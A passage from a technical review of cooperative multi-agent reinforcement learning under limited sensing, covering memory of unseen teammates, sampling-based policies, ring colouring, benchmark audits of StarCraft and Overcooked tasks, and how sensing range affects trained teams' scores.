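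The second agent moves left, towards the larger reward, and finds the square occupied. It turns back towards the smaller reward, but after one step it can no longer see its teammate. Because it has no memory, it turns left again and repeats this cycle forever. DeWeese and Qu call this "penalty jittering". The first agent earns a discounted total of 2,000 and the second earns nothing, whereas a team with full visibility earns 2,405.

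Their fix lets agents remember teammates they can no longer see. Before the task begins, the method computes a plan for a larger visibility radius, called the thinking radius. During the task, each group estimates where previously seen agents are now, adds these estimates to what it currently sees, and takes the action the plan prescribes for the combined picture.

A thinking radius of 2 does not help on the line, because the second agent still forgets too soon. With a radius of 3, the agent still turns back, but it travels further first, and the team earns 2,070. With a radius of 4, the team earns 2,328.

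The next table compares this method with two policies from the 2024 paper on four tasks. One policy ignores every agent out of view. The other treats any agent that leaves the group as permanently gone.

| Task | Ignores unseen agents | Assumes they never return | Remembers them | Full visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewarded ends of a line | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,328 | 2,405 |
| Separate to collect rewards, then meet | 202 | 400 | 464 | 464 |
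| Blocked path with a costly shortcut | 0 | 0 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Two agents approach one target | −1,088 | −1,088 | −202 | 9 |

On the blocked path, an agent without memory backs away from the obstacle, loses sight of it and walks towards it again. With memory, it loses only the time it spent discovering the obstacle. Memory is not enough in the last task, where agents incur a penalty when they come within 20 units of each other. With a visibility of 20.5, they don't see each other until this has happened. Memory prevents them from repeating the mistake, but the first collision still makes their total negative.

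If the environment is deterministic and all agents start within view, each can track the others perfectly from then on. DeWeese and Qu prove that performance then approaches that of full visibility as the thinking radius and planning horizon grow, no matter how short the actual range is. In general, their worst-case bound still shrinks at the same rate as in the 2024 paper as visibility increases, so the evidence for the improvement at short range comes mostly from these small simulations.

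### A random sample of teammates

In a large group, an agent may need to know only how many others are in each state, not which ones. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) studies $n$ interchangeable local agents and one global agent. Every agent observes the global agent's state, and the local agents affect one another only through the global agent. In one example, the global agent chooses which part of a damaged warehouse the local agents should clean.

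Here $k$ is a number of agents rather than a distance. At each step, the global agent observes $k$ randomly chosen local agents, and each local agent observes $k-1$ others. Each agent treats its sample as the whole population and applies a policy trained for a team with $k$ local agents. With high probability, this performs worse than the best policy that observes every agent by at most order $1/\sqrt{k}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

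An opinion poll works the same way. If half of all robots are carrying a load, a random sample of 100 gives an estimate of that share with a typical error of 5 percentage points, and a sample of 400 reduces the error to 2.5. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many observations. Population size hardly matters, so a sample of the same size works about as well for 10,000 robots as for a million.

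The rate at which the bound shrinks as $k$ grows is more informative than the bound's value. Suppose each agent has two states and two actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. In a very large population, the bound then exceeds the highest possible return until $k$ is nearly 1,500. In the simulations, performance improved steadily as $k$ grew.

An ordinary sensor detects nearby teammates, not a random sample of the team. A robot in a crowded aisle that counts its nearest teammates will overestimate how crowded the warehouse is, and a slightly longer sensing range may only add more robots from the same crowd. The theorem therefore supports using messages from randomly chosen teammates across the team, but not relying on a short sensing range.

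Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, removed the local agents' samples. Each local agent now observes only its own state and the global agent's, while the global agent still samples $k$ local agents. This weakens the guarantee, which is now that changing only the global policy, or only the policy the local agents share, gains at most about $1/\sqrt{k}$. As in the two-bit game, policies that meet this condition can still perform much worse than the best ones.

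### The same sensors on two rings

Agents that interact only with their neighbors may still need information from farther away. For example, robots spaced around a circular track might each have to use a different radio channel from the robots on either side. Every constraint involves only two adjacent robots, but the sensing range they need depends on how many channels there are.

Computer scientists call this colouring a ring and study it in the LOCAL model of distributed computing, where every node exchanges messages with its neighbours in each round. After $t$ rounds, a node can learn everything within distance $t$ and nothing beyond it. *Distributed Computing in the Asynchronous LOCAL model* (2019) notes that any $t$-round algorithm is equivalent to one in which each node first collects all the information within distance $t$ and then decides alone. We can therefore treat the number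 of rounds as a sensing range, provided that each node has a unique identity number that others within range can read.

#### Three channels

With three channels, the robots can start by using their identity numbers as channels and then reduce the number of channels, which is far too large at first. Suppose they agree on which direction is clockwise. Each robot writes its number in binary and finds the lowest position $i$ where it differs from the next robot clockwise. Its new number consists of $i$ and its own bit at that position. Two neighbours cannot get the same new number, because if they chose the same $i$, their bits there differ.

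Twenty-bit numbers are enough to label a million robots. The first round reduces them to 40 possible values, and the next three rounds reduce those to 12, 8 and then 6. Three more rounds remove the three surplus values, one per round. In each, the robots with the value being removed switch to a channel that neither neighbour is using. The whole procedure takes seven rounds.

The number of rounds grows with $\log^* n$, the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of $n$ before the result is at most 1. Taking logarithms repeatedly from 65,536 gives 16, 4, 2 and 1, so its $\log^*$ is 4. Nathan Linial proved that this growth is unavoidable, since any deterministic algorithm that colours a ring of $n$ nodes with three colours needs at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log^* n - 1$ rounds (as stated in Laurinharju and Suomela, 2014, *Linial's Lower Bound Made Easy*).

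*Exact bounds for distributed graph colouring* (2015) gives an upper limit of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log^* n + 3$. Because $\log^* n$ is at most 5 for every $n$ below 10¹⁹⁷²⁸, a range of six robots in each direction is enough for any ring anyone could build.

#### Two channels

With two channels and an even number of robots, a solution exists, but the channels must alternate around the ring, so one robot's choice fixes all the others. *Invitation to Local Algorithms* (2024) explains that this is difficult because two distant nodes cannot determine whether the distance between them is even or odd.

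With 1,000 robots and a range of 249, each robot sees 499 robots, including itself. Two robots on opposite sides can therefore have views that don't overlap and leave two robots unseen by either. Moving one unseen robot from the stretch on one side of the pair to the stretch on the other doesn't change either view, so both robots choose the same channels as before. But the move changes the distance between them from even to odd or from odd to even, so their choices must be wrong in one of the two arrangements.

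A range of at least 250 is therefore necessary, and 500 is sufficient because every robot then sees the whole ring. The robots can all assign channel 1 to the lowest-numbered robot and alternate channels around the ring from there. Both figures double for a ring twice as long.

Whether nearby information is enough also depends on how the team is scored. Suppose every twentieth robot or so carries a visible marker, and the others alternate channels starting from the nearest marker anticlockwise. With a sensing range of about 20, at most one pair of neighbouring robots per marker shares a channel. The team loses at most about 5% if its score is the share of neighbouring pairs on different channels, but it may score zero if a single clash makes the whole network fail.

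### A test for a new task

To test whether a range is sufficient, look for two situations that are identical within an agent's view but call for different actions. If there are none, the agent loses nothing by not seeing further. If there are some, the loss depends on how often they occur and how much the wrong action costs. Let $x$ be everything the agent sees or remembers, and $z$ everything else. With its teammates' policies held fixed, the value of seeing $z$ before choosing the next action is

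$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Q(x, z, a)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(x, z, a) \mid x\big]\Big]$$

In the first term, the agent chooses after seeing $z$, and in the second it must choose one action for all the possibilities that look the same. An experimenter can estimate this in a simulator by fixing everything within range, varying the rest at random, and recording how often the best action changes and by how much.

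Suppose a forager with a sensing range of 1 stands in a corridor. One item of food, worth 1 and light enough to lift alone, is equally likely to be four cells to the west or four to the east. If the forager knew which, it would take three steps and lift the food, for a discounted reward of 0.97 at a discount factor of 0.99. Without knowing, it walks three cells one way and, if it finds nothing, turns back and tries the other. Its average reward is then 0.94, only 0.03 lower. If a door closed behind it after its first step, it could not turn back, and the average would fall to 0.485. A short range therefore lowers reward much less when agents can correct their mistakes and have time to do so.

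Testing one agent at a time can miss information that is useful only when several agents have it, as in the two-bit game. The test is therefore worth repeating with the longer range given to the whole team and all the policies free to change.

The last step is to repeat the comparison at several ranges. If the loss falls by a constant factor with each extra unit of range, a sensor with modest range is enough. If it falls like $1/k$, halving the loss requires doubling the range. On the two-channel ring where a single clash makes the whole team fail, 1,000 robots still have no reliable solution when the range is extended from 10 to 20.

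## Whether the standard benchmarks require hidden information

Suppose the food in the foraging grid always appears in the same corner, and the agents always start in the same cells. With a sensing range of 1, the agents can't see most of the grid, but they don't need to, because each can learn a fixed series of moves to the corner and lift the food at a set time step. If the food instead appears somewhere new in every episode, the agents have to find it and respond to what they see. Both tasks are partially observable by the formal definition, but only a high score on the second shows that a team can cope with limited sensing.

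### StarCraft without observations

In 2023, Ellis, Cook and colleagues, in *SMACv2*, showed that many maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge resemble the task with fixed food. If a task always starts in the same state and involves no chance, a deterministic joint policy produces the same actions in every episode. The agents could simply play those actions back, so some optimal policy uses only the agent's identity and the time step:

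$$a_{i,t} = f_i(t)$$

An open-loop policy ignores observations, while a closed-loop policy responds to them. Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop policies with MAPPO, then tried QMIX on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not fully solved. On four maps, including one with two stalkers and three zealots on each side, open-loop MAPPO won as often as a policy with full observations. With 27 marines against 30, it won less often than the closed-loop policy but still had a high win rate. The open-loop approach failed altogether on only four maps, including one with five marines against six and a corridor where six zealots face 24 zerglings.

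These policies were not completely blind, because they also received a list of available actions, which includes an attack on an enemy only when that enemy is within shooting range. A policy that attacks enemy 3 whenever possible and otherwise moves east will walk east until enemy 3 comes within range, then fire. The list therefore supplies some of the feedback that the experiment was meant to remove.

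In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues blanked out all information about the units and trained a new network to predict QMIX's estimates of the team's value. On the corridor map, the network's typical error was 7.8% of the average value, compared with 3.7% when nothing was blanked out. The error stayed below 12% on every map except five marines against six, where it was 21% (14% with full information). So on most maps, the time step was enough to predict fairly well how a battle was going.

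### The redesigned battles

Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent observes something that matters for the actions of another agent, which doesn't know it and can't infer it from its own observation. This rarely happens in the original challenge. Units can see further than they can shoot and the armies start close together, so teammates mostly see the same enemies and can attack whatever is in view.

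SMACv2 draws unit types and starting positions at random in each episode. The enemy either mirrors the team's positions across the map or surrounds the team. Each unit type also has its own sight and shooting range. No open-loop policy learned to play any of the 15 new scenarios well. On the new maps tested, blanking out the units raised the prediction error by at least 12% of the average value, compared with at most 7% on the old maps.

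Random starts force agents to look around, but teammates may still see the same things. The extended partial observability challenge addresses this with six agents against five enemies. The first agent to see an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Each teammate has probability $p$ of also being able to see that enemy in range, and otherwise cannot see it at all during the episode. With $p = 1$, every agent can see every enemy in range. With $p = 0.5$, an average of 3.5 of the six agents can see a given enemy, and with $p = 0$ only one can.

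The value of $p$ made little difference until Ellis and colleagues removed the list of available actions. Without the list, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps with $p = 1$ but struggled with $p = 0$, and $p = 0.5$ was about as hard as $p = 0$. They attribute the difficulty at $p = 0.5$ to agents needing to concentrate fire on one target when each teammate has only a 50% chance of seeing it.

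Restoring the hidden information raises the win rate, so the information matters here. It is less clear how much of the gap a better team could close without it. Part of the gap comes from information that nobody on the team has, because if the only agent able to see an enemy dies, none of the survivors can see that enemy.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

In their 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues extended this kind of check to seven groups of tasks. They trained teams with MAPPO and with IPPO, its independent counterpart, in which each agent has its own critic. With each algorithm, they trained both reactive and recurrent policies, using 10 random seeds. The tasks included SMAX, a faster version of the StarCraft challenge, and MaBrax, where each agent controls part of a simulated robot's body.

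Most of the measures use conditional mutual information. $\mathbb{I}(X; Y \mid Z)$ is how much learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $Z$. In the table, $O$ is an agent's current observation, $A$ is its current action, and $H$ is its history up to the previous step.

| Measure | Formula | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| Memory gap | $J(\pi_{\text{recurrent}}) - J(\pi_{\text{reactive}})$ | recurrent policies earn more |
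| History-action relevance | $\mathbb{I}(H_i; A_i \mid O_i)$ | an agent's past helps predict its action, beyond what it sees now |
| Private information flow | $\mathbb{I}(H_i, O_i; A_j \mid H_j, O_j)$ | agent $i$'s information helps predict agent $j$'s action, beyond everything $j$ has seen |
| Action coupling | $\mathbb{I}(A_i; A_j \mid O_i, O_j)$ | simultaneous actions are related, beyond what the current observations explain |
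| Directed information | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathbb{I}(H_{i,t}; A_{j,t} \mid H_{j,t})$ | agent $i$'s past helps predict what $j$ does next, beyond $j$'s own past |

Tessera and colleagues divide each information measure by the uncertainty to be explained, so a value of 0.1 means that 10% of that uncertainty is removed. Estimates from limited data can be positive even when two variables are unrelated, so the audit sets a baseline by shuffling each agent's actions within each episode and recomputing the measure. A property counts as present if its estimate exceeds the average shuffled value for any agent under any of the training set-ups. Memory counts as helpful only if recurrent policies also earn significantly more reward than reactive ones.

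| Tasks | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
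| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **All** | **16 of 37** | **26 of 37** | **24 of 37** | **30 of 37** |

History-action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved returns in only 16, of which 12 are SMAX battles. These gains are compatible with the success of open-loop policies in StarCraft, because a recurrent policy can use its memory to count time steps, which is all an open-loop policy needs. A benefit from memory therefore doesn't prove that agents are working out where unseen enemies are.

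A missing benefit also doesn't prove that memory is useless. Perfectly trained recurrent policies would never do worse than reactive ones, but in 14 of the 37 scenarios the median difference in return favored the reactive policies. In one MaBrax task, recurrent policies scored about 1,000 points lower. The training difficulties behind these results could hide a real benefit of memory in other scenarios.

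### A problem with the information measures

The result for private information flow needs more caution, because its exact value is zero for every team in the audit. Each agent acts on its own history alone, so once that history is known, nothing a teammate has seen can improve the prediction of the agent's action. If a teammate's information reaches the agent through a hint or a movement, it becomes part of the agent's own history, and the formula subtracts it.

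Reactive policies provide a similar check. Their actions depend only on the current observation, so their exact history-action relevance is also zero. Yet the audit reports a history-action relevance of 0.46 and a private information flow of 0.50 for reactive IPPO agents controlling a four-part ant robot.

One likely cause is that the estimator compares situations that are similar but not identical. A second record of the same events, such as a teammate's observations, then helps to identify the situation more precisely, so it appears to carry extra information. Shuffling the actions cannot rule this out, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations.

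The threshold is also lenient. An estimate that varied symmetrically around its baseline would exceed it half the time. With four independent training set-ups, at least one estimate would exceed its baseline 15 times in 16. Tessera and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostic tools rather than pass-or-fail tests, and advise caution in borderline cases.

Directed information avoids the first problem because it leaves out the agent's current observation. If a teammate has just moved into view or put down an ingredient, the teammate's past can help predict the agent's next action. The memory result is also better supported than the count of 26 because it is based on measured returns.

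### The two versions of Overcooked

The first version of the kitchen game Overcooked is fully observable, so neither cook has private information. *OvercookedV2* traces most of the failures between unfamiliar partners in that version to situations the cooks had never met in training. When training episodes began from a wider mix of situations, the average score with unfamiliar partners rose from 138 to 193 in one layout, close to the 200 that cooks earned with their training partners. In another layout, it rose from 59 to 140.

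The second version's designers argue that limiting each cook's view does not by itself make communication necessary, so they also hid the recipe. The recipe changes between episodes and appears on an indicator that only a nearby cook can see. In one layout, the cook preparing the dish cannot see the indicator, and training from a wider mix of situations no longer solved the problem. Cooks there scored 156 with their own partners and −17 with unfamiliar ones.

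Tessera and colleagues found private information flow in one of the five original layouts and nine of the 11 in the second version, and they take this as validation of the measure. The detailed estimates also fit the designers' argument. The higher of the reactive and recurrent estimates for IPPO averages 0.04 across the original layouts, 0.06 across the second version's adaptations of them, and 0.10 across the six layouts built around a hidden recipe. The measure seems to respond to how much the two cooks' views of the kitchen differ, even though its exact value should be zero in every case.

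Memory did not help in any of the second version's layouts. Cooks trained together may not need it, because they often signal the recipe by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. The ingredient stays there, so a cook can look at it instead of remembering it.

### Three particle tasks

The particle environments are small two-dimensional worlds where agents move towards landmarks. The audit's three tasks differ in who knows what and how agents can share it:

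- In Simple Reference, two agents observe each other's goals and can exchange messages of ten numbers.
- In Speaker-Listener, a stationary agent sees the goal and guides a moving agent through messages of three numbers.
- In Simple Spread, agents must cover different landmarks without messages.

Memory improved returns in all three tasks, but the same algorithm, recurrent MAPPO, produced different behaviour in each. In Simple Reference, where information about goals is available at every step, history-action relevance was lowest, at about 0.06. In Speaker-Listener it was about 0.10, and directed information was the highest of the three, at over 0.15, which makes sense because the speaker's message affects what the listener does next. In Simple Spread, directed information was about 0.12, and history-action relevance and private information flow were both at their highest. An agent there can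 tell which landmarks its teammates are heading for only from their movements.

A separate test added random noise to the observations of reactive IPPO agents. Returns fell more in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference, which would be expected because the agents' actions depended more on the current observation in Simple Spread. Tessera and colleagues warn that stronger dependence does not guarantee a larger drop in return, because statistical dependence need not be causal.

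### Conventions that replace observation

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that teams with recurrent policies often succeed through simple conventions, rather than by learning to keep track of both the environment and their teammates' behaviour.

Their main experiment is a prediction game for four agents. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. Each agent observes only the previous actions of its two neighbours, and the team earns more when the predictions are accurate. If the agents always choose the same actions, they can predict one another without observing anything.

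Recurrent teams scored 9.97 and reactive teams 9.59. Teams that received no observations, not even the time step, scored between 8.94 and 9.23. The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed cycles, such as choosing action 1 three times, then action 2 three times. Scores fell to between 4.04 and 4.80 for all types of team.

The results were different when agents trained with these partners from the start. Each partner began every episode at a random point in its cycle, so a learner had to observe it to predict its next action. Recurrent agents learned to do this, reactive agents did worse, and agents without observations failed. The network architecture could evidently support this inference, but agents had no reason to learn it in the original game.

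Whether the benchmarks need to change, as Tessera and colleagues conclude, depends on what they are for. In the original game, a fixed convention is a good solution because the objective is to score well with the teammates an agent trained with. It is a failure only if the score is supposed to measure how well agents interpret unfamiliar partners or infer hidden states.

The same paper reports that agents without observations also earned substantial returns on some MaBrax tasks. In Hanabi, by contrast, actions depended strongly on observations, but reactive policies did about as well as recurrent ones. The agents could see the entire discard pile at every step, so they had less to remember. A task can therefore require agents to use what they see without requiring memory.

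### What a score can show

A high score shows that a team's policy works with its training partners and under the benchmark's starting conditions. To learn whether limited sensing made the task harder, an experimenter also needs to measure the team's score without observations, without memory, and with the hidden information restored. If restoring the information improves the score, it was useful to those policies. If the score doesn't improve, the task may not require the information, or the algorithm may have failed to use it.

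The audit found that memory helped in none of these layouts, but it tested only networks trained with IPPO and MAPPO and paired with their own partners. The finding may not hold for other methods or unfamiliar partners. In Chirra and colleagues' experiment, programs written by language models coordinated far better with unfamiliar partners on OvercookedV2 layouts than trained networks did. The programs' private memory may have helped, though the experiment does not isolate its contribution.

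Formal checks can establish what a task requires without relying on any trained policy. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) studied a grid game in which an agent can block a laser of its own colour so that a teammate can pass. They translated each level into a logical formula and used a solver to check whether the team could win within a fixed number of steps without such help. Whole teams succeeded in up to 79% of trials on unseen levels that could be won without help, but in at most 0.4% on levels that required it. On the levels that required help, an average of up to 29% of agents still reached an exit, so a score that gives credit for each exit would overstate the agents' ability to cooperate.

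Their certificates concern cooperation, not hidden information. An equivalent test for sensing would compare the best possible returns with and without the hidden information, as in the tiger problem, but this is feasible only for small tasks. For larger benchmarks, researchers have to compare trained teams, which can mislead. In the battle between two colossi and 64 zerglings, for example, Zhao and colleagues found that the performance of ordinary QMIX depended heavily on its sensing range after one million training steps. Yet Ellis and colleagues' open-loop QMIX, trained for up to ten million steps, performed well on the same map with no sensing range. A longer range may have helped QMIX learn faster without revealing anything it needed to win.

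## Giving each agent a wider view

Experimenters test the effect of sensing range by keeping the team and task fixed and changing only how far each agent perceives. A longer range never makes an ideal team perform worse, but trained teams sometimes perform much worse with it and sometimes much better.

### Hunters and scouts

In one of the earliest experiments, Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained hunters to catch randomly moving prey on a small grid. A hunter perceived prey only within its visual depth, the number of cells it could see in each direction. It observed only the relative position of the nearest prey, or a default value if none was in view. It learned a table with one value for each action under each possible observation.

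Hunters caught their prey in fewer steps as their visual depth increased, whether they worked independently or shared what they saw.

Extra observations from another agent had mixed effects. Tan first gave a lone hunter a scout that wandered at random, could not catch anything, and reported any prey it saw. The hunter used these reports only when it saw no prey itself. After training, the hunter caught prey faster with a scout than without one, and the advantage grew with the scout's visual depth.

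Then two hunters scouted for each other. This beat hunting independently at the greatest visual depth, but at the shortest it slowed the hunters down during training and made no difference afterwards. Tan explains that a short-sighted hunter could not stay with the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up, so the partner kept receiving reports that were out of date before it could act on them.

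A larger table also takes longer to fill in. With a visual depth of $d$, a hunter has $(2d+1)^2 + 1$ possible observations of the prey, which is 26 at a depth of 2 and 82 at a depth of 4. When two hunters had to catch the prey together, Tan let each of them observe its partner's position too, which squares these numbers to 676 and 6,724. These hunters started more slowly than hunters that ignored each other, but eventually performed far better.

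### The sight-range dilemma

Modern teams use neural networks instead of tables, so they can generalise from one observation to similar ones, but they can still do worse with a longer sensing range. Agents with a short range miss things they need, while agents with a long range have to learn from a lot of irrelevant input. Researchers call this the sight-range dilemma.

Liao and colleagues used QMIX to measure the effect of sensing range in all three standard benchmarks, with five training runs per setting. In the tiny warehouse, two robots averaged 5.846 deliveries per episode at range 3 and 1.486 at range 5. In StarCraft, the win rate was lower at range 21 than at the standard range of 9 on all six maps. The last column of this table shows their own method, which could set the range to any multiple of 3 up to 21.

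| StarCraft map | Range 9 | Range 15 | Range 21 | Range chosen during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 10.2% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| 8 marines against 9 | 45.2% | 23.4% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 40.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 68.0% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 71.6% | 49.8% | 29.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 85.4% | 80.8% | 78.4% | 73.6% |
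| MMM2 (mixed armies with medical units) | 69.0% | 57.2% | 19.0% | 71.4% |

The runs varied a lot. On MMM2 at range 21, the standard deviation across the five runs was 26.6 percentage points, larger than the average win rate.

The foraging results are less clear. Four foragers collecting two items in cooperative mode scored 0.972 with a range of 6 and 0.769 with a range of 10. With four items, they scored 0.277 and 0.338, a small difference in favor of the wider range. The two ranges are also closer than they look, because an agent with a range of 6 sees the whole 10x10 grid from any of the 16 central cells.

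#### Choosing a range for each episode

Liao and colleagues' method, Dynamic Sight Range Selection, treats the choice of range as a bandit problem. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Before each episode $e$, the method gives every candidate range $d$ a score:

$$\text{score}_e(d) = \bar r_e(d) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln \min(e, w)}{n_e(d)}}$$

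$n_e(d)$ is how many of the last $w$ episodes used range $d$, and $\bar r_e(d)$ is the team's average return in them. The average covers only recent episodes because the policies keep changing, and a range that failed early in training may work well later. The square root is a bonus for ranges the team has rarely used lately, and $c$ sets its size. All the agents use the range with the highest score for the whole episode. QMIX, or any other algorithm, then learns from the episode as usual. Liao and colleagues set $c$ to 2 and $w$ to 5,000.

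Suppose the team is choosing between ranges 2 and 10. Over the last 5,000 episodes, it used range 2 in 4,950, with an average return of 0.5, and range 10 in the other 50, with an average of 0.3. Range 2's score is 0.58 and range 10's is 1.13, so the team tries range 10 again despite its lower average. If the averages stayed the same, range 10's bonus would shrink until the team used that range in about 8% of episodes. After training, the team keeps whichever range has the highest average return.

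In foraging, the method usually started with short ranges and moved to longer ones. In the tiny warehouse, it used longer ranges before settling on a range of 1. On the one StarCraft map where Liao and colleagues plotted its choices against fixed ranges, it moved from 6 to 12 and outperformed every fixed range.

The method's gains over a fixed long range are large. In cooperative foraging with four items, the score rose from 0.338 to 0.798 when the longest available range was 10. But in StarCraft, the method is clearly better than the standard range of 9, which a designer could have kept, on only one map, with ten marines against eleven. With three stalkers and five zealots on each side, it did worse than all three fixed ranges. No method learned the larger warehouse, named "small", where every average was below 0.2 deliveries.

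Part of the gain may come from changing the range during training, regardless of which range is finally chosen. In the foraging task, Liao and colleagues also tried a fixed schedule that increased the range from 2 to 10 in five equal stages. It outperformed a constant range of 10, but performance dipped at each switch and stayed below the bandit's.

The set of candidate ranges also matters. Choosing among 2, 6 and 10 worked better than choosing among 1, 6 and 10 or among 3, 6 and 10, because foragers learn quickly with a range of 2. Offering all ten ranges slowed training. The final choice is therefore a less reliable guide to buying sensors than it seems, since a range can have a low average because the team has had little practice with it.

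#### A second input that grows with range

StarCraft provides the full state that QMIX's mixer needs, but Liao and colleagues instead gave the mixer all the agents' observations joined end to end, as the foraging and warehouse software does by default. A longer sensing range therefore changed the inputs to both the policy and the mixer. If eight marines can each see the entire battle, the mixer receives eight descriptions of it, each from a different position.

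In the paper's appendix, with eight marines against nine, QMIX's results declined as the sensing range grew when the mixer used joined observations. The decline was less noticeable when the mixer used the game's own state. In another test, all eight marines had unlimited range, and only the number of observations joined for the mixer varied. The win rate fell significantly as that number rose. Each policy had the same view throughout, so the mixer's input must have caused the fall.

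The fall on MMM2 from 69.0% to 19.0% therefore does not measure how a wider view affects the policies. Still, the mixer cannot explain everything. Liao and colleagues also tested foraging with VDN and two independent learners, and all three did much better when the bandit could shorten the range, even though none of them has a mixer that takes the state.

### A map where QMIX improved with range

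Two years earlier, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration*, had found the opposite on another StarCraft map. One flying scout and ten ground units have to destroy a single enemy. The scout and the enemy start together in one of the four corners, and the ground units start at random positions without knowing which corner it is. Yu and colleagues trained QMIX at six ranges, then tested each team on the training set-up and on three new sets of starting positions:

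| Range | Training positions | Scout near the enemy's corner | Scout and enemy together anywhere | Scout in the middle, far from the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.3% | 38.1% | 24.5% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 64.3% | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| 15 | 66.7% | 61.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| 20 | 72.2% | 70.7% | 51.9% | 9.0% |
| 25 | 95.1% | 91.5% | 52.9% | 20.7% |
| 30 | 98.9% | 94.3% | 67.7% | 48.5% |

The difference in tasks explains much of the conflict with Liao and colleagues' results. Success here depends on knowing which corner the enemy is in. Ground units lack this information, and a longer range makes them more likely to see the enemy or the scout beside the enemy. On the maps in the earlier table, the armies start close together and a range of 9 already exceeds the shooting range, so most of what a range of 21 adds is too far away to affect a unit's next action.

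The mixer's input probably matters too. Standard QMIX, which Yu and colleagues used as their baseline, gives the mixer the game's own state, so a longer range does not fill the mixer's input with duplicates. Liao and colleagues note that their results with the game's state resemble the 2023 results. But removing the duplicates would only explain why a longer range does no harm, and the hidden corner is still needed to explain a rise from 39% to 99%.

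A smaller difference is that Liao and colleagues divided all input distances by 9, whatever the range. With a range of 21, a unit at the edge of view therefore has a scaled distance of 2.3, whereas in the standard game this value never exceeds 1. Neural networks often learn less well from larger inputs, though nobody has tested whether that mattered here.

Nobody has trained QMIX on both kinds of map with both kinds of mixer input, which would settle the matter. Until then, the evidence best supports the hidden corner as the reason for the rise and the duplicated input as the reason for much of the fall.

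### Why extra information can lower a trained team's score

These results do not contradict the proof about ideal teams, because the experiments compare policies that an algorithm found in a limited number of steps, not the best possible policies.

A longer range can make the search harder by adding inputs. Liao and colleagues' networks had 128 units per layer, so connecting a warehouse observation to one layer takes about 9,000 weights at range 1 and 109,000 at range 5. The robots must learn all of these weights from the same rare deliveries. In foraging and StarCraft, a longer range adds no inputs, but more of the existing inputs change from step to step.

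Many of these numbers are irrelevant, and some will correlate with success by chance. Suppose a robot has made five deliveries, and each cell in its view was equally likely to be occupied or empty when it picked up the shelf. The probability that a given cell was occupied all five times is 1/32. With the 9 cells visible at range 1, there is a 25% chance that at least one was occupied every time. With the 121 cells visible at range 5, the chance is 98%. A network may then learn to wait until a particular cell is occupied, even though that cell has nothing to do with the task.

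This problem should shrink with training, because more deliveries would expose the coincidence. Liao and colleagues' foraging curves fit that prediction. After two million steps, foragers with a range of 2 were ahead, followed by those with ranges of 4 and then 6, so an experimenter who stopped there would have recommended the shortest range. By the end, the team with a range of 2 had stopped improving and the other two had overtaken it.

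The effect of sensing range also depends on the learning algorithm. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) tested two methods with six foragers, four items and ranges of 2, 4 and 8. Both methods used QMIX's mixer and trained for a million steps. ELV, which builds a compact set of learned concepts from each agent's observation, had similar final returns at all three ranges. MA²E did much worse than ELV at ranges 2 and 4 and caught up only at 8. In the same game, Liao and colleagues' teams often did better with shorter ranges.

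#### Learning the wrong cue

A team can also learn to use distant information in a way that works only in training. In the last column of Yu and colleagues' table, the win rate falls from 51.2% at range 10 to 9.0% at range 20, although the longer range did better on the training positions. During training, the scout always starts beside the enemy. A ground unit that sees the scout from far away can win by heading for it, but this fails when the scout starts in the middle of the map. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern. The win rate recovers to 48.5% at range 30, which probably brings the enemy itself into view more often.

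This is overfitting, because the policy relies on a pattern in the training episodes that the task does not guarantee. A short sensing range prevents this overfitting only when it happens to hide the misleading cue.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams*, also report that limiting range prevents overfitting, but their range determines which agents average their network weights with each other. Whatever the range, each policy receives only its agent's own position and goal number. The agents find their way through a grid of rooms. Those with unlimited range learned fastest but then got worse, while those with limited range kept improving for all 2,500 episodes. The result is about how widely agents should share what they have learned, and it provides little evidence about sensing range.

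### Shortening the range after training

Fog or damage may also weaken a robot's sensors after training. A team trained with a short range can learn habits that suit that range, such as searching in a pattern or staying close together, but a team whose range shrinks later has to act on observations that no longer mean what they did in training.

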